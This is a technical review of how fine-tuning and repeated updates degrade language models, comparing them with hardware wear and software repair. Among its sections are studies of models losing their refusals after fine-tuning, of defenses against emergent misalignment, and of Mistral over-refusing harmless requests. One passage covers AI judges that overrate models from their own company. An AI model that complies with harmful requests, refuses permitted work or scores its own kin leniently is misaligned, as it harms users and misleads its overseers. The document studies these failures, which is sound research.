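Training on suitable responses made both Llama and Mistral safer than the originals, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Matching the original model prevented most of the drift but also preserved the original's faults. The result is acceptable for Llama if its owner does not mind the refusals, but Mistral still complied with almost half of the harmful requests. Neither method noticeably reduced what the models learned about the new tasks. Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples lowered Mistral's excessive refusals by 11 to 15 points but raised its compliance with harmful requests by 1 to 6 points.

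Bach and colleagues compared methods that need no safety examples. The figures are the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with, averaged over the four rounds.

| Method | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| A random fifth of the examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| KL penalty for departing from the original's output | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
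| Penalty for changing important weights | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| Separate weight directions for each task | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| The fifth with middling gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Selecting examples with moderate gradients worked best, but training on a random fifth of the examples also helped, so some of the benefit came from using less data. The selection took 51% more computation, and Llama 3.1 still complied with a far larger share of harmful requests than the 3.2% it had started with.

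The KL penalty barely helped here, even though matching the original model worked well for Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, who compared outputs on harmful requests and similar-looking harmless ones. The penalty is usually calculated on ordinary task data, which would leave answers to harmful requests much freer to change. Differences in penalty strength may also have contributed.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that a KL penalty reduced general misalignment by about 95%, as did a method that acts on directions associated with undesirable character traits. But the penalty made it harder for models to learn tasks that required a large change from their original behaviour. The researchers concluded that the best defence was to mix carefully selected safety examples into the training data, because the models could still learn their new tasks.

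Constraining weight updates has had mixed results. Guo and colleagues' SafeAnchor finds the weight directions that matter most for responses to safety examples, usually about eight per layer, and mostly prevents training from moving the weights along them. It also retrains on safety examples if refusals fall by more than 5%. After five rounds, the safety score was 81.6, compared with 24.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. In the persona experiments, however, removing directions from the weight gradients didn't prevent emergent misalignment, even though removing the same directions from the activations did. Editing the weights after fine-tuning didn't remove the misalignment either.

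SafeAnchor's score still fell by about 2 points in each round, possibly because it penalises departures from the previous version's output, which already reflects the losses from earlier rounds. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado always compared the model with the original, which avoids this problem but also ties every later version to the original's behaviour. No published study has tested either approach over the dozens of updates that a product may receive.

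## Whether weights wear out like hardware

Several of the failures described so far get worse as a model goes through more updates, much as a machine deteriorates with use. Engineers have long-established methods for predicting when machines will fail, which would be useful if they also worked for a model's weights. These methods rely on at least one of three assumptions: that failures come from physical deterioration, that the failure rate depends on age, and that redundant units fail independently.

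### Failure rates and the bathtub curve

The failure rate h(t), also called the hazard rate, is the probability per unit of time that a unit which has worked until age t fails at that moment. The probability that a new unit survives to age t is

R(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

If the rate is a constant λ, this becomes R(t) = e^(−λt). A pump with a constant rate of 0.1 failures a year has a 90% chance of surviving one year and a 61% chance of surviving five. If it still works after ten years, it is as likely to survive the next year as a new pump, so replacing it before it fails gains nothing.

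Many real machines instead follow a bathtub curve. Arnold, Chukova and Hayakawa (2023), in *Bayesian non-parametric specification of bathtub shaped hazard rate functions*, describe a high early failure rate, then a long period with few failures, then a rising rate at the end of life. In a large group of units, the early failures come from those with manufacturing defects. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) writes the curve as a sum:

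h(t) = h₀ + h_I · e^(−t/τ) + h_W · (t/η)^(β−1)

The first term is constant, the second shrinks as defective units fail, and the third grows with age if β is greater than 1. Models of batteries, bearings and pumps often include the third term. Sudden faults in chips occur at a roughly constant rate, but only after the early failures are over.

Failure can be measured against the length of a task or conversation instead of calendar time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies a constant failure rate to models that carry out multi-step tasks, with task length in place of age. Under a constant rate, a model that completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour would be expected to complete 80% of those that take about 19 minutes. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) counts the turns of adversarial conversation a model withstands. The median was about four turns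 in the conversations that had drifted most and about eight in those that had drifted least. Neither result shows that weights age, because the weights stay the same and the count restarts with each task or conversation.

### Physical deterioration

Weights are numbers in a file. Calculating with them doesn't wear them out, and an intact file contains the same model after ten years. A developer can copy the file exactly, compare the copies bit by bit, and restore an earlier version, which engineers call rollback. Disks do decay, but *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that storage systems commonly use error-correcting codes and similar checks, which make lasting storage faults easier to detect.

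The chips that run the model do wear out. Electric fields gradually create defects in a transistor, which raise its threshold voltage, the voltage at which it switches on. According to Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, the rise approaches 50 millivolts after about ten years. A transistor's delay is roughly proportional to

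1 / (V_supply − V_threshold)

If a transistor's threshold voltage rises from 300 to 350 millivolts, the transistor becomes 11% slower with a supply of 800 millivolts and 20% slower with a supply of 600. If a signal then arrives too late for the chip's clock, the circuit uses a wrong value.

Sarmadi and colleagues simulated a chip built to run a four-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. They measured ageing by the share of time the transistors spend under stress, from 0% for a new chip to 100% for the worst case. At 0.8 volts, accuracy fell by 30% at an ageing level of 30% and by up to 70% at 35%. The drop was abrupt because errors accumulated from layer to layer.

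However, the simulated chip ran at the highest speed a new chip could sustain, without the safety margin that designers normally add. Lengthening the clock period by 2.7% kept accuracy stable almost to the end of the chip's life. The weights never changed, so the same weights would have worked normally on a new chip.

A fault can also flip a single bit of a weight in a chip's memory. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, flipping exponent bit j multiplies or divides the number by 2^(2^j). Flipping the lowest exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into 1, and flipping the highest turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Reloading the file removes either error, but the two affect the output very differently, so you can't judge how well a network works by counting hardware faults.

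Mean time between failures, the usual measure for repairable machines, equals 1/λ when the failure rate λ is constant. It is hard to apply to neural networks because it requires a definite moment of failure, and a network with a few damaged weights may only become slightly less accurate. Bolt (1992), in *Fault tolerance in artificial neural networks*, asked whether such networks are inherently fault tolerant.

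Hardware faults during training can do lasting harm. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without signalling an error, and that result can end up in the weights. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists ageing components among the causes and cites a warning from ByteDance that one corrupted gradient can contaminate the update on every participating machine. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that permanent defects may appear only under some operating conditions. Xia and colleagues report that Google's Gemini team estimated silent corruption could affect its training every one to two weeks.

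To see which faults last, Xia and colleagues trained two language models with 124 and 135 million weights and flipped four bits in each of 100,000 numbers at 1% of the steps. Many faults raised the loss sharply, but later training largely corrected them. Faults in the queries and keys, from which a model calculates how much each earlier token counts, hardly changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. A developer who watches for sudden jumps in the loss would miss them. Every copy saved after the fault would preserve the damage exactly, and going back to an earlier copy would help only if the developer knew which one came before the fault. To catch these faults, Xia and colleagues calculate the queries and keys twice and compare the results. Together with checks on the rest of the model that need less computation, this added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time.

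### Frozen models and changing data

A frozen model can lose accuracy even on hardware that works perfectly, because the conditions it is used in change. For example, *Validation is not enough* describes how hospital workflows, record-keeping and treatment keep changing after a system has passed its tests.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, called this decline "AI aging". They tested four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets about weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. Each model trained on one year of data and then made predictions for a later period without further training. They ran 20,000 simulations with random starting dates and gaps, and calculated

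relative error = error after the gap / error at the time of training

The error grew over time in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. In some cases the typical error stayed low but the worst errors grew. For a few models, the error hardly changed for several years. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year while a linear model stayed accurate.

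A frozen model always gives the same prediction for the same input, so its error can change only if the inputs or the right answers do. Vela and colleagues conclude from such contrasts that changes in the data cannot fully explain the decline, but the contrasts show that some models are more sensitive than others to the same change. The decline also differs from hardware wear because replacing the model with a fresh copy would not fix it, whereas replacing a worn bearing with an identical new one would.

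The 91% figure applies to small models that predict numbers in fields where conditions often change. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading it as the share of medical AI tools that will degrade.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, studied the effect in language models. They trained a separate model with 411 million weights on web text from each year and tested it on text from every other year. They measured

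ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

where L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. Subtracting L(t, t) allows for the fact that text from some years is harder to predict. The extra loss grew smoothly with the gap between the years, and it grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text.

Released models did not always do worse on newer material. Thomas and colleagues found that two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were less accurate at predicting citations for newer scientific papers, but more accurate at answering questions about newer news. The news questions covered 2007 to 2020, years before the models existed, so this trend reflects the date of the material and not the age of the models. The date still matters when forecasting accuracy. For 19 open models on 12 datasets, predicting the next year's score from the latest year's gave an error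 about a third smaller than predicting it from the average of all earlier years.

The clearest declines are on questions about facts that a model could not have learned. In *TiEBe* (2025), accuracy on questions about world events was fairly stable for 2015 to 2022 and dropped for 2023 to 2025, around the dates when the models' training data end (their cutoffs). The evidence is weaker for tasks that require no new facts. Nine models in *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) all scored 6 to 24 percentage points lower on puzzles posted after their cutoffs than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier. But there were only 56 recent puzzles, and only the three largest drops exceeded twice their standard error. The recent puzzles may also have been harder, and *Tracking Adaptation Time* says that harder data are easy to mistake for a failure of the model.

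A model can also seem to have aged because it saw some of the old test questions in training and so does better on those than on new ones. *Test of Time* (2025) found no decline after the training cutoff in eight leading models over 26 months, using questions that a language model had written from scientific papers. Another test had shown a decline, but it disappeared when a model rephrased the questions.

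If a real shift in the data caused the problem, the developer has to update the model or give it newer information. Rolling back to an earlier version makes the problem worse because that version was trained on even older data.

### Age counted in updates

Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest measuring the age of an AI system in calls to its algorithm or, for a self-driving car, in miles driven. For damage caused by retraining, the natural unit is the update. Let hₙ be the probability that the nth update makes a model fail a requirement it has met until then. The probability that it still meets the requirement after n updates is

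R(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

If models wore out, hₙ, the probability of failure at update n, would rise with n. If it rose in equal steps from 1% at the first update to 10% at the tenth, about 57% of models would survive all ten updates. About the same share would survive if the probability stayed at 5.5%. At the eleventh update, however, the risk would be 11% in the first case and 5.5% in the second. A developer who looks only at the total after ten updates therefore can't tell whether the models are wearing out.

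Experiments on weight edits show both patterns. The ROME edits that disabled a model also broke a fresh one, so this kind of failure could happen at any time, as it would under a constant failure rate. The edits that triggered collapse with MEMIT did not break a fresh model, so earlier edits had probably weakened the edited model, which is much closer to wear-out. Most of the Zyphra models also began to lose plasticity only after long training.

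*Linger and Lose* (2026) comes close to measuring a failure rate for weights. It tested small language models whose weights can take only three values. All eight runs held at a learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.0002 eventually collapsed, and the risk was lower at other rates. When the collapsed models trained again at their original learning rate, they reached only about half the capacity of a new model given the same amount of training. The damage therefore outlasted the conditions that caused it, as wear does. But the risk depended on how long a model had trained at a dangerous learning rate, so total training time alone would not have predicted it.

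A developer can undo damage to a model's weights exactly by rolling back to a copy saved before it occurred, whereas a mechanic can't return a worn bearing to its earlier condition. Rollback also removes whatever the later updates taught the model, and repeating those updates in the same way would probably repeat the harm. The developer could instead add replay, for example, or train the restored version once on all the new material. Some further training reverses damage without a rollback, as when DPO restored most of the Llama models' ability to follow instructions. The number of updates therefore predicts damage poorly unless the developer also knows what each update trained the model to do, and how.

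The early part of the bathtub curve has no close equivalent in models either. A manufacturer can run new units for a while and discard those that fail, because only some have defects. All copies of a model version have the same weights, so if one has defective weights, they all do.

Nobody appears to have published a failure curve for a language model over a long series of ordinary updates. Measuring one would be expensive because each chain of updates provides only one first failure for a given requirement, so researchers would need many chains. To estimate a 5% failure probability at a particular update with a standard error of 2 percentage points, they would need about 120 separate chains that had not failed before that update. Companies have long update histories, but Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that OpenAI had not released benchmark data for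 every update.

The nearest published measurement is in *ForTIFAI* (2025), which retrained models repeatedly on generated text. It counted a model as failed when its score on a knowledge test fell below 75%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Models failed between the first and second generations with ordinary training, and after three generations with a modified loss. These failure times come from a severe form of retraining and do not show how the risk of failure changes over a typical product's updates.

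### Redundant models

Engineers often protect a critical system with a second channel that does the same job. If each channel fails on 1% of demands and the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of demands (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). If the channels share all their faults, both fail on 1% of demands, and the second adds no protection.

Channels can fail together without influencing each other. In terms of the operational profile, the probability of a joint failure is

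p_both = Σ P(x) · F₁(x) · F₂(x)

where F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the two channels' probabilities of failing on demand x. Suppose that a tenth of the demands are difficult, that each channel fails on 10% of those, and that neither fails on the rest. Each channel still fails on 1% of all demands, but both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, ten times the figure for independent failures.

Keeping two copies of the same weights on different chips protects against temporary hardware faults, which is why calculating the queries and keys twice works. It gives almost no protection against faults in the weights, because both copies give the same wrong answers, apart from differences caused by random sampling.

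Retraining a model from different random starting weights leaves many of its errors unchanged. Two image classifiers that Yan and colleagues trained this way were each wrong on 21.7% of the images. Exactly one of them was wrong on 10.4%, so both were wrong on 16.5%, compared with 4.7% if their errors had been independent.

Language models from different companies also share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. On that set, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with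 the same base architecture.

Some pairs agreed much more often. When a Llama 3.1 model and a Llama 3.2 model that can also read images were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time, which Kim and colleagues say is consistent with one being based on the other. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of their joint errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. These two models were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, so an operator who had paired them for diversity would have gained almost nothing. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies.

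The harm from a joint failure depends on whether the system notices it. Suppose a program compares two models' answers and asks a person to decide when they differ. If both models are wrong on 10% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the program accepts a wrong answer on 6% of questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that accounts for both rates. It divides the number of questions on which the models give the same wrong answer by the number on which at least one is wrong. If exactly one model is wrong on another 10% of questions, the measure is 6/20, or 30%.

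Some shared errors come from the questions. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models gave wrong answers to 160 of more than 12,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, there would almost certainly have been no such question, even if each model had been wrong 60% of the time. But the models would also all be marked wrong on a question that was unusually hard or had a mistake in its official answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question where all four models chose D but the official answer was B. It also found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some errors that each made with high confidence, though its sample of 46 questions was too small to establish how common this is.

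Shared errors also weaken systems in which one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company to judge the others' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones.

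## Whether repairs to a model work like repairs to software

Software does not wear out either, so the engineers who maintain it rely on other assumptions. They expect a fault to have a location, a repair to affect only the part they change, and repairs to make failures rarer. They also expect a restart to cure a program that misbehaves after running for weeks. Ordinary software meets these expectations only partly. If a model's weights met them all, a developer could treat an update as a large bug fix and borrow software engineers' methods.

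### How software behaves under repair

Programmers often get repairs wrong. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and one commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. The rate was 39% for concurrency bugs, which appear when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. More than a quarter of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never worked on those files before.

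The software researcher Capers Jones, quoted in the blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), gave a lower estimate. He said that about 7% of repairs contain a new defect, rising above 20% in very complex and poorly structured programs. Jones counted only new defects, whereas the figures from Yin and colleagues probably also include fixes that left the original bug in place.

Structure matters because programs rarely stay as their designers left them. In 1980 Meir Lehman published five laws of software evolution. The first, as reproduced in *Laws of Software Evolution* (2021), is that a program in use must keep changing or become less and less useful. Another is that each change makes a program more complex unless somebody works to simplify it. Later studies did not find growing complexity in every project.

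*Software Aging* (Parnas, 1994) describes both processes as ageing. Parnas said that a program he had written in 1960 would still do its job perfectly if he could find the right computer, but nobody would want to use it. He called the other cause of ageing "ignorant surgery", meaning changes by people who do not understand the original design. Each such change adds an exception to the design, and after many of them neither the designers nor the maintainers understand the program. In some cases he reports, each corrected error introduced more than one new error on average, so the owners had to abandon the product or at least stop repairing it.

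Leaving a bug alone can be sensible. Many of the faults that Adams studied at IBM would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years, or 0.0002 failures a year. Suppose that fixing one has a 7% chance of adding a fault that causes a failure every five years. The fix then adds an expected 0.014 failures a year, 70 times as many as it removes. With a 7% chance of adding a fault, the fix is worthwhile only if the added fault would cause, on average, less than one failure in 350 years.

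A program can still improve over time despite faulty fixes. Linux more than doubled in size between 2003 and 2011, yet its faults per line of code fell.

### Finding the fault

To find out why the cash machine debited a cancelled withdrawal, a programmer can run its program one step at a time until something goes wrong. This works because, as Zhao notes, a fault in an unchanging, deterministic program always recurs with the same input and state. It also works because the programmer knows what each line is for. Anyone who knows the bank's rules can see that the line that debits the account too early breaks them.

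No rule determines what a single weight should be. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) point out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that developers need machine learning when they can't express the desired behaviour in ordinary program logic. A weight of 0.37 is therefore neither right nor wrong in itself. The two-weight model from the discussion of forgetting has weights of (1, 1) and gives 2 for the input (1, 1). If the right answer is 3, any pair of weights that adds up to 3 corrects the error, including (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1.5, 1.5), so neither original weight is the faulty one. These repairs give different answers for other inputs, so the choice between them matters.

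Interpretability research, which studies a network's internal calculations, can narrow the search. Researchers used it to find the layer that ROME edits, the refusal direction and the directions linked to emergent misalignment. In each case, intervening at one place changed the model's behaviour, which is good evidence that the place matters.

Such evidence doesn't show that the same weights have no other function. ROME's edits to the layer it had located also changed the answers to neighbouring facts. Further training may also make a location invalid. Removing the refusal direction had far less effect on a version of Llama 3 that had been trained on added refusals, even after the researchers located the direction again. These methods also need a clear contrast, such as between harmful and harmless requests, which is harder to construct for a complaint as broad as worse answers to legal questions.

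Some faults can be located in the training process, though not in the weights. A developer can recognise a mislabelled example or a badly chosen reward as wrong, much as a programmer recognises a bad line of code. But deleting a bad reward, such as the thumbs-up signal that OpenAI suspected in GPT-4o's case, does not change the weights. The developer has to train the model again, which may change many other answers.

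### Keeping a repair local

Parnas recommended a design principle called information hiding, in which the designer predicts which decisions are likely to change and confines each to a small part of the program. In a billing program, for example, one part might contain all the tax rules. The other parts pass it an amount and receive the tax, and this agreed exchange is called the interface. When the tax rate changes, a programmer changes only that part. Parnas complained that programmers rarely applied the principle well, though it had been known since the early 1970s.

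In machine learning, by contrast, Sculley and colleagues state the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model predicts a delivery time in minutes as twice the distance in kilometres plus the number of stops, and that routes have on average one stop per kilometre. An engineer finds that the stop counts are unreliable, removes them and retrains the model. The engineer did not mean to change how the model uses distance, but the weight for distance rises from 2 to about 3, because it now also accounts for the average effect of the stops. A route of 4 kilometres with four stops still gets a prediction of 12 minutes, but the prediction for a route of the same length with one stop rises from 9 minutes to 12.

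Sculley and colleagues apply the principle to training settings, the selection of data and practically every other adjustment. Taken literally, it is an exaggeration, since most correct answers stay correct after a typical update. But a developer can't tell in advance which ones will. Compilers and linkers give programmers some help with this problem, because they can list the parts of a program that depend on a given piece of code. Sculley and colleagues found that similar tools for data were much less common.

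A well-maintained software interface protects all the code that uses it, including code written later. The AlphaEdit method comes closest to giving a model's weights such an interface, but its protection is approximate and covers only facts that resemble those in its sample.

A developer can also leave the model alone and correct its output with a second model. Sculley and colleagues warn that this creates a "correction cascade". Suppose a model overestimates delivery times by 10 minutes and the second model subtracts 10. If somebody later retrains the first model and removes its bias, the combined system will underestimate by 10 minutes until somebody changes the second model too. With several layers of corrections, improving any single part can make the whole system worse. Changing the first model can also break programs that other teams may have built on its output without telling its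 developers.

Repairs to code are also easier to withdraw one at a time. If the third of five changes to a program causes harm, a programmer can often remove it and keep the fourth and fifth. Rolling a model back to its second round of training to undo the third also discards the fourth and fifth, because those rounds started from weights that the third had changed.

### Reliability growth and imperfect repair

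A repair that is not local can raise a model's overall failure rate even when it fully solves the problem it targets. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of request, which makes up 0.1% of its use. An update fixes this but raises the probability of failure on every other request by 0.2 percentage points. The overall failure rate then rises by about 0.1 points, but a developer who tests only the repaired requests will see no failures.

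Software engineers often assume the opposite, that failures become rarer as a team finds and repairs faults. They call this reliability growth. Cusick (2019), in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering*, dates the first mathematical models of software reliability to between 1967 and the early 1970s, when researchers adapted methods from hardware. A well-known later one, by Goel and Okumoto, is

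m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here m(t) is the expected number of failures by time t, a is the number of faults at the start, and b is the rate at which each remaining fault causes a failure. The model assumes that every fault is equally likely to cause a failure and that the team repairs each one perfectly as soon as it does. The number of faults left at time t is then a·e^(−bt), and the failure rate is b times that number.

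With 100 faults and b = 0.05 per week, the program at first fails five times a week. After 60 weeks, the team has found about 95 faults, and the program fails about once every four weeks. The probability of no failure in the next week is then 78%. After 120 weeks it is 99%, and it keeps rising toward 100%.

Real repairs are imperfect. If each fix adds an average of 0.2 new faults, repairing the original 100 adds 20, repairing those adds 4, and so on. The total number of fixes is

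100 + 20 + 4 + 0.8 + … = 100/(1 − 0.2) = 125

Growth also slows, and the team needs 75 weeks instead of 60 to get down to five faults. At Jones's figure of 7%, about 108 fixes would be enough. The number of faults never falls if each fix adds one fault on average, and it grows if each fix adds more than one, as in the worst cases that Parnas describes.

Adams's findings contradict the assumption that all faults are equally likely to appear. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so the first repairs help a lot and later ones help less and less. The Musa–Okumoto model accounts for this with a curve that gradually flattens but never levels off.

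Hong and colleagues doubt that the reliability of an AI system approaches 100% as testing continues. The performance of an AI algorithm depends more on its operating environment than that of traditional software does, and some of its errors may be impossible to remove. For example, if a blurred X-ray fits one diagnosis with a probability of 70% and another with 30%, even the best possible model will be wrong on 30% of such images. They cite a model by Bastani and Chen that adds a constant to the failure rate:

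failure rate = ab·e^(−bt) + c

If c is 0.5 failures a week in the example, no amount of testing can raise the probability of a failure-free week above e^(−0.5), or 61%. However, part of this limit comes from the task and would also apply to an ordinary program that read the same blurred X-rays.

AI systems can still improve with testing. Hong and colleagues reviewed data on self-driving cars that four companies tested in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The researchers counted how often, per thousand miles, the system or the backup driver decided that the driver had to take over. The estimated rate fell over time for Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI but stayed the same for Zoox. The cars also run a lot of ordinary software, so the data don't show that repairs to neural networks caused the improvement.

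The growth formulas are hard to apply to weights because a model has no countable stock of faults from which to set the value of *a*. The number of new errors per repair is also unlikely to be stable. A programming team can estimate its rate of faulty fixes from past work and expect something similar next month. For a model, the number of broken answers depends on the data, the learning rate and the size of the weight change, so the rate after a gentle update with replay is a poor guide to the rate after a later update without it. For every 100 questions on which Qwen 3 was reliably better than Qwen 2.5, it was reliably worse on 83 others. This ratio doesn't measure new faults per fix, because Qwen 3 was a complete new release and its developers weren't trying to repair those particular questions. If a team did introduce 0.83 new faults per fix, it would need almost 600 fixes to remove 100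 faults.

### Ageing through accumulated state

Researchers also use "software ageing" for a problem that Parnas deliberately treated as separate. A program that runs for weeks may fail to release memory it no longer needs, so the computer gradually slows down or stops. *Adaptive Detection of Software Aging under Workload Shift* (Moura, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) lists such leaks among the usual causes, along with fragmented resources and accumulated internal errors. If a server has 16 gigabytes free and loses 50 megabytes an hour, it runs out after about 13 days. Restarting it every week prevents the failure. Engineers call such a planned clean-up and restart "software rejuvenation".

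Restarting software clears the accumulated state but doesn't fix the fault that causes it. Cusick remarks that computer users have learned to treat rebooting as a quick fix when the real failure is in the design. How often to restart depends on use, since heavier workloads bring on the symptoms sooner.

A frozen model's weights don't change while people use it, so a restart reloads the same weights. Restarting may clear a problem in the serving software, and starting a new conversation discards a long history that was affecting the answers. But an error caused by the weights will remain after a restart.

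An agent can age in a way that a frozen model can't. An agent is a model with software around it that lets it carry out tasks and, in many products, keep a memory between sessions. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, describe the memory after each session as

M_next = U(M, H; θ)

where M is the current memory, H is the latest conversation, and U is the procedure that updates the memory. θ stands for the procedure's settings, including which model writes the memory. The output of each session becomes part of the input to the next, so a detail that one session drops may be missing from all later ones.

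The AgingBench test plants facts in a series of artificial conversations and later asks the agent about them. The main version has 50 sessions totaling about 122,000 tokens. Ten memory systems were tested on it with several models. The table gives results for some of these systems with GPT-4o mini. "Lost" is the share of facts no longer in memory at the end. "Crowded out" is the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on facts still in memory as similar facts accumulated. "Outdated" is the share of changed facts for which the agent gave an old value.

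| Memory system | How it works | Lost | Crowded out | Outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Keeps the raw text and searches it | 0 | 37 | 57 |
| MemoryOS | Turns conversations into entries and searches them | 0 | 35 | 87 |
| Self-managed | The model keeps its own notes | 76 | 17 | 50 |
| Summarize | Keeps a summary | 88 | 15 | 56 |
| Consolidating | Rewrites the whole memory to fit a limit | 88 | 16 | 19 |

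No system did best on everything. Those that kept all the text lost nothing but often retrieved the wrong passage or an outdated one. The consolidating memory tracked changes well but lost facts that had never changed. When naive RAG missed a fact, it seldom declined to answer and increasingly gave a value that belonged to somebody else, so a user would have had little warning of the error. However, the prompt asked for a bare value, which discouraged answers such as "I don't know".

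A better model helped only with the steps it carried out. With GPT-6 Luna instead of GPT-4o mini, the self-managed notes lost 9% of the facts instead of 76%, but the searches in Naive RAG crowded out as many facts as before. Changing the model partway through could also do damage. When another model took over the consolidating memory from Claude Haiku 4.5 at session 30, the memory lost an additional 64% of its stored facts compared with a run without the change. The new model was probably Haiku 5.5, which lost 88% when it maintained this memory from the start. The new model was worse at preserving the old one's notes, although the update had not harmed either model's weights.

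Restarting such an agent with an empty memory would clear the outdated and confusing entries, but also everything useful it had stored. A leaking server can safely lose memory its program no longer needs, but an agent's memory is the reason for keeping it running. Zhu and colleagues therefore count a memory flush among the events that can cause ageing. An operator who has kept the original conversations can rebuild the memory from them, perhaps with a better method. If the system has kept only its latest summary, any details missing from that summary can't be recovered.

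The developer can at least find out which step failed. Zhu and colleagues ask the same questions under three conditions: with the agent's normal memory, with a perfect search of what it stored, and with the relevant passages from the original conversations. If accuracy is 50%, 70% and 95%, then poor searching accounts for 20 points of the lost accuracy, poor storage for 25, and the model's use of the right information for the last 5. They treat this breakdown as a guide to where to start a repair, not an exact division of causes. They also warn that direct questions probably make agents look more reliable than they are, because accuracy fell when a task required the same fact without naming it.

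When updates have damaged a model's weights, the closest equivalent to restarting software is retraining from scratch, which is expensive and can make the model get questions wrong that it used to get right. Continual backpropagation, which resets idle units, resembles a partial restart, but it is meant to restore the model's ability to learn rather than the knowledge it has lost.

### Differences of degree and differences of kind

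A sceptic might reply that a neural network is only an extreme case of a badly structured program, since large software has hidden connections too. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, describes chains in which the fix for one regression introduces another. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because old experimental code was still in its system. Parnas's account of a product that nobody understands any more would also fit the weights of a large model. Every update to those weights is ignorant surgery in his sense, since there is no original design for the developer to know.

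Much of this argument is right. Faulty repairs, unexpected side effects and errors that testing never removes occur in both software and models, and badly maintained software may do worse than a carefully updated model. These are differences of degree, and so is ageing through memory, because an agent's memory is mostly ordinary data. A developer can read a wrong entry and correct it without changing the others, so the memory is much more like a conventional database than like the weights.

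Repairing a model differs in kind from repairing software. A programmer writes down the new behaviour, and a colleague can check the reasoning for inputs that nobody has tried. For example, the colleague can see from the code that it refuses any withdrawal larger than the balance, whatever the amount. At a 1968 conference, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that whether anyone can guarantee a program's correctness depends greatly on its structure, as Cusick recounts. A developer who trains a model instead supplies examples or scores, and learns how the model handles other inputs mainly by testing it. Old test results therefore carry over less easily to a new version of a model than to a program with one changed module.

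A single network also differs in kind from software because it has no internal boundaries. An operating system can prevent one program from writing to another's memory, but no barrier separates a network's knowledge of law from its knowledge of physics. Developers can create one by using separate models for separate jobs, as Sculley and colleagues suggest for problems that divide naturally, but they then lose some of the benefit of shared weights.

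Software engineers can also fix bad structure by refactoring, which means reorganising a program without changing what it does. They can test each small step against the old behaviour. Lehman's law of growing complexity makes an exception for this kind of work. Over several years, a team can turn a tangled program into one with clear modules that are safer to repair. Nobody has a comparable method for a large model's weights. Retraining can produce a better model, but it doesn't keep all the old answers, and the new weights are no easier to repair than the old ones.

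## What tests of the old version say about the new one

A developer who has tested a model thoroughly would like the results to still apply after an update. How well they apply depends on what the tests established about the old version and how often the new version's answers differ from the old one's.

### How failure-free tests limit the failure rate

Suppose a model has a probability p of failing on each demand, and testers try n independent demands. The probability that the model passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails once in 1,000 demands has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 in a row. If a model does pass them all, testers can claim with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.1%. In general, the 95% limit after n demands without a failure is about

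3/n

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A single failure in 3,000 demands raises the 95% limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

The 95% means that a model worse than the limit would pass less than 5% of the time, not that this model has a 95% chance of being good enough. This matters when a developer tests one version after another. If 14 versions each fail once in 1,000 demands, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass the test by luck.

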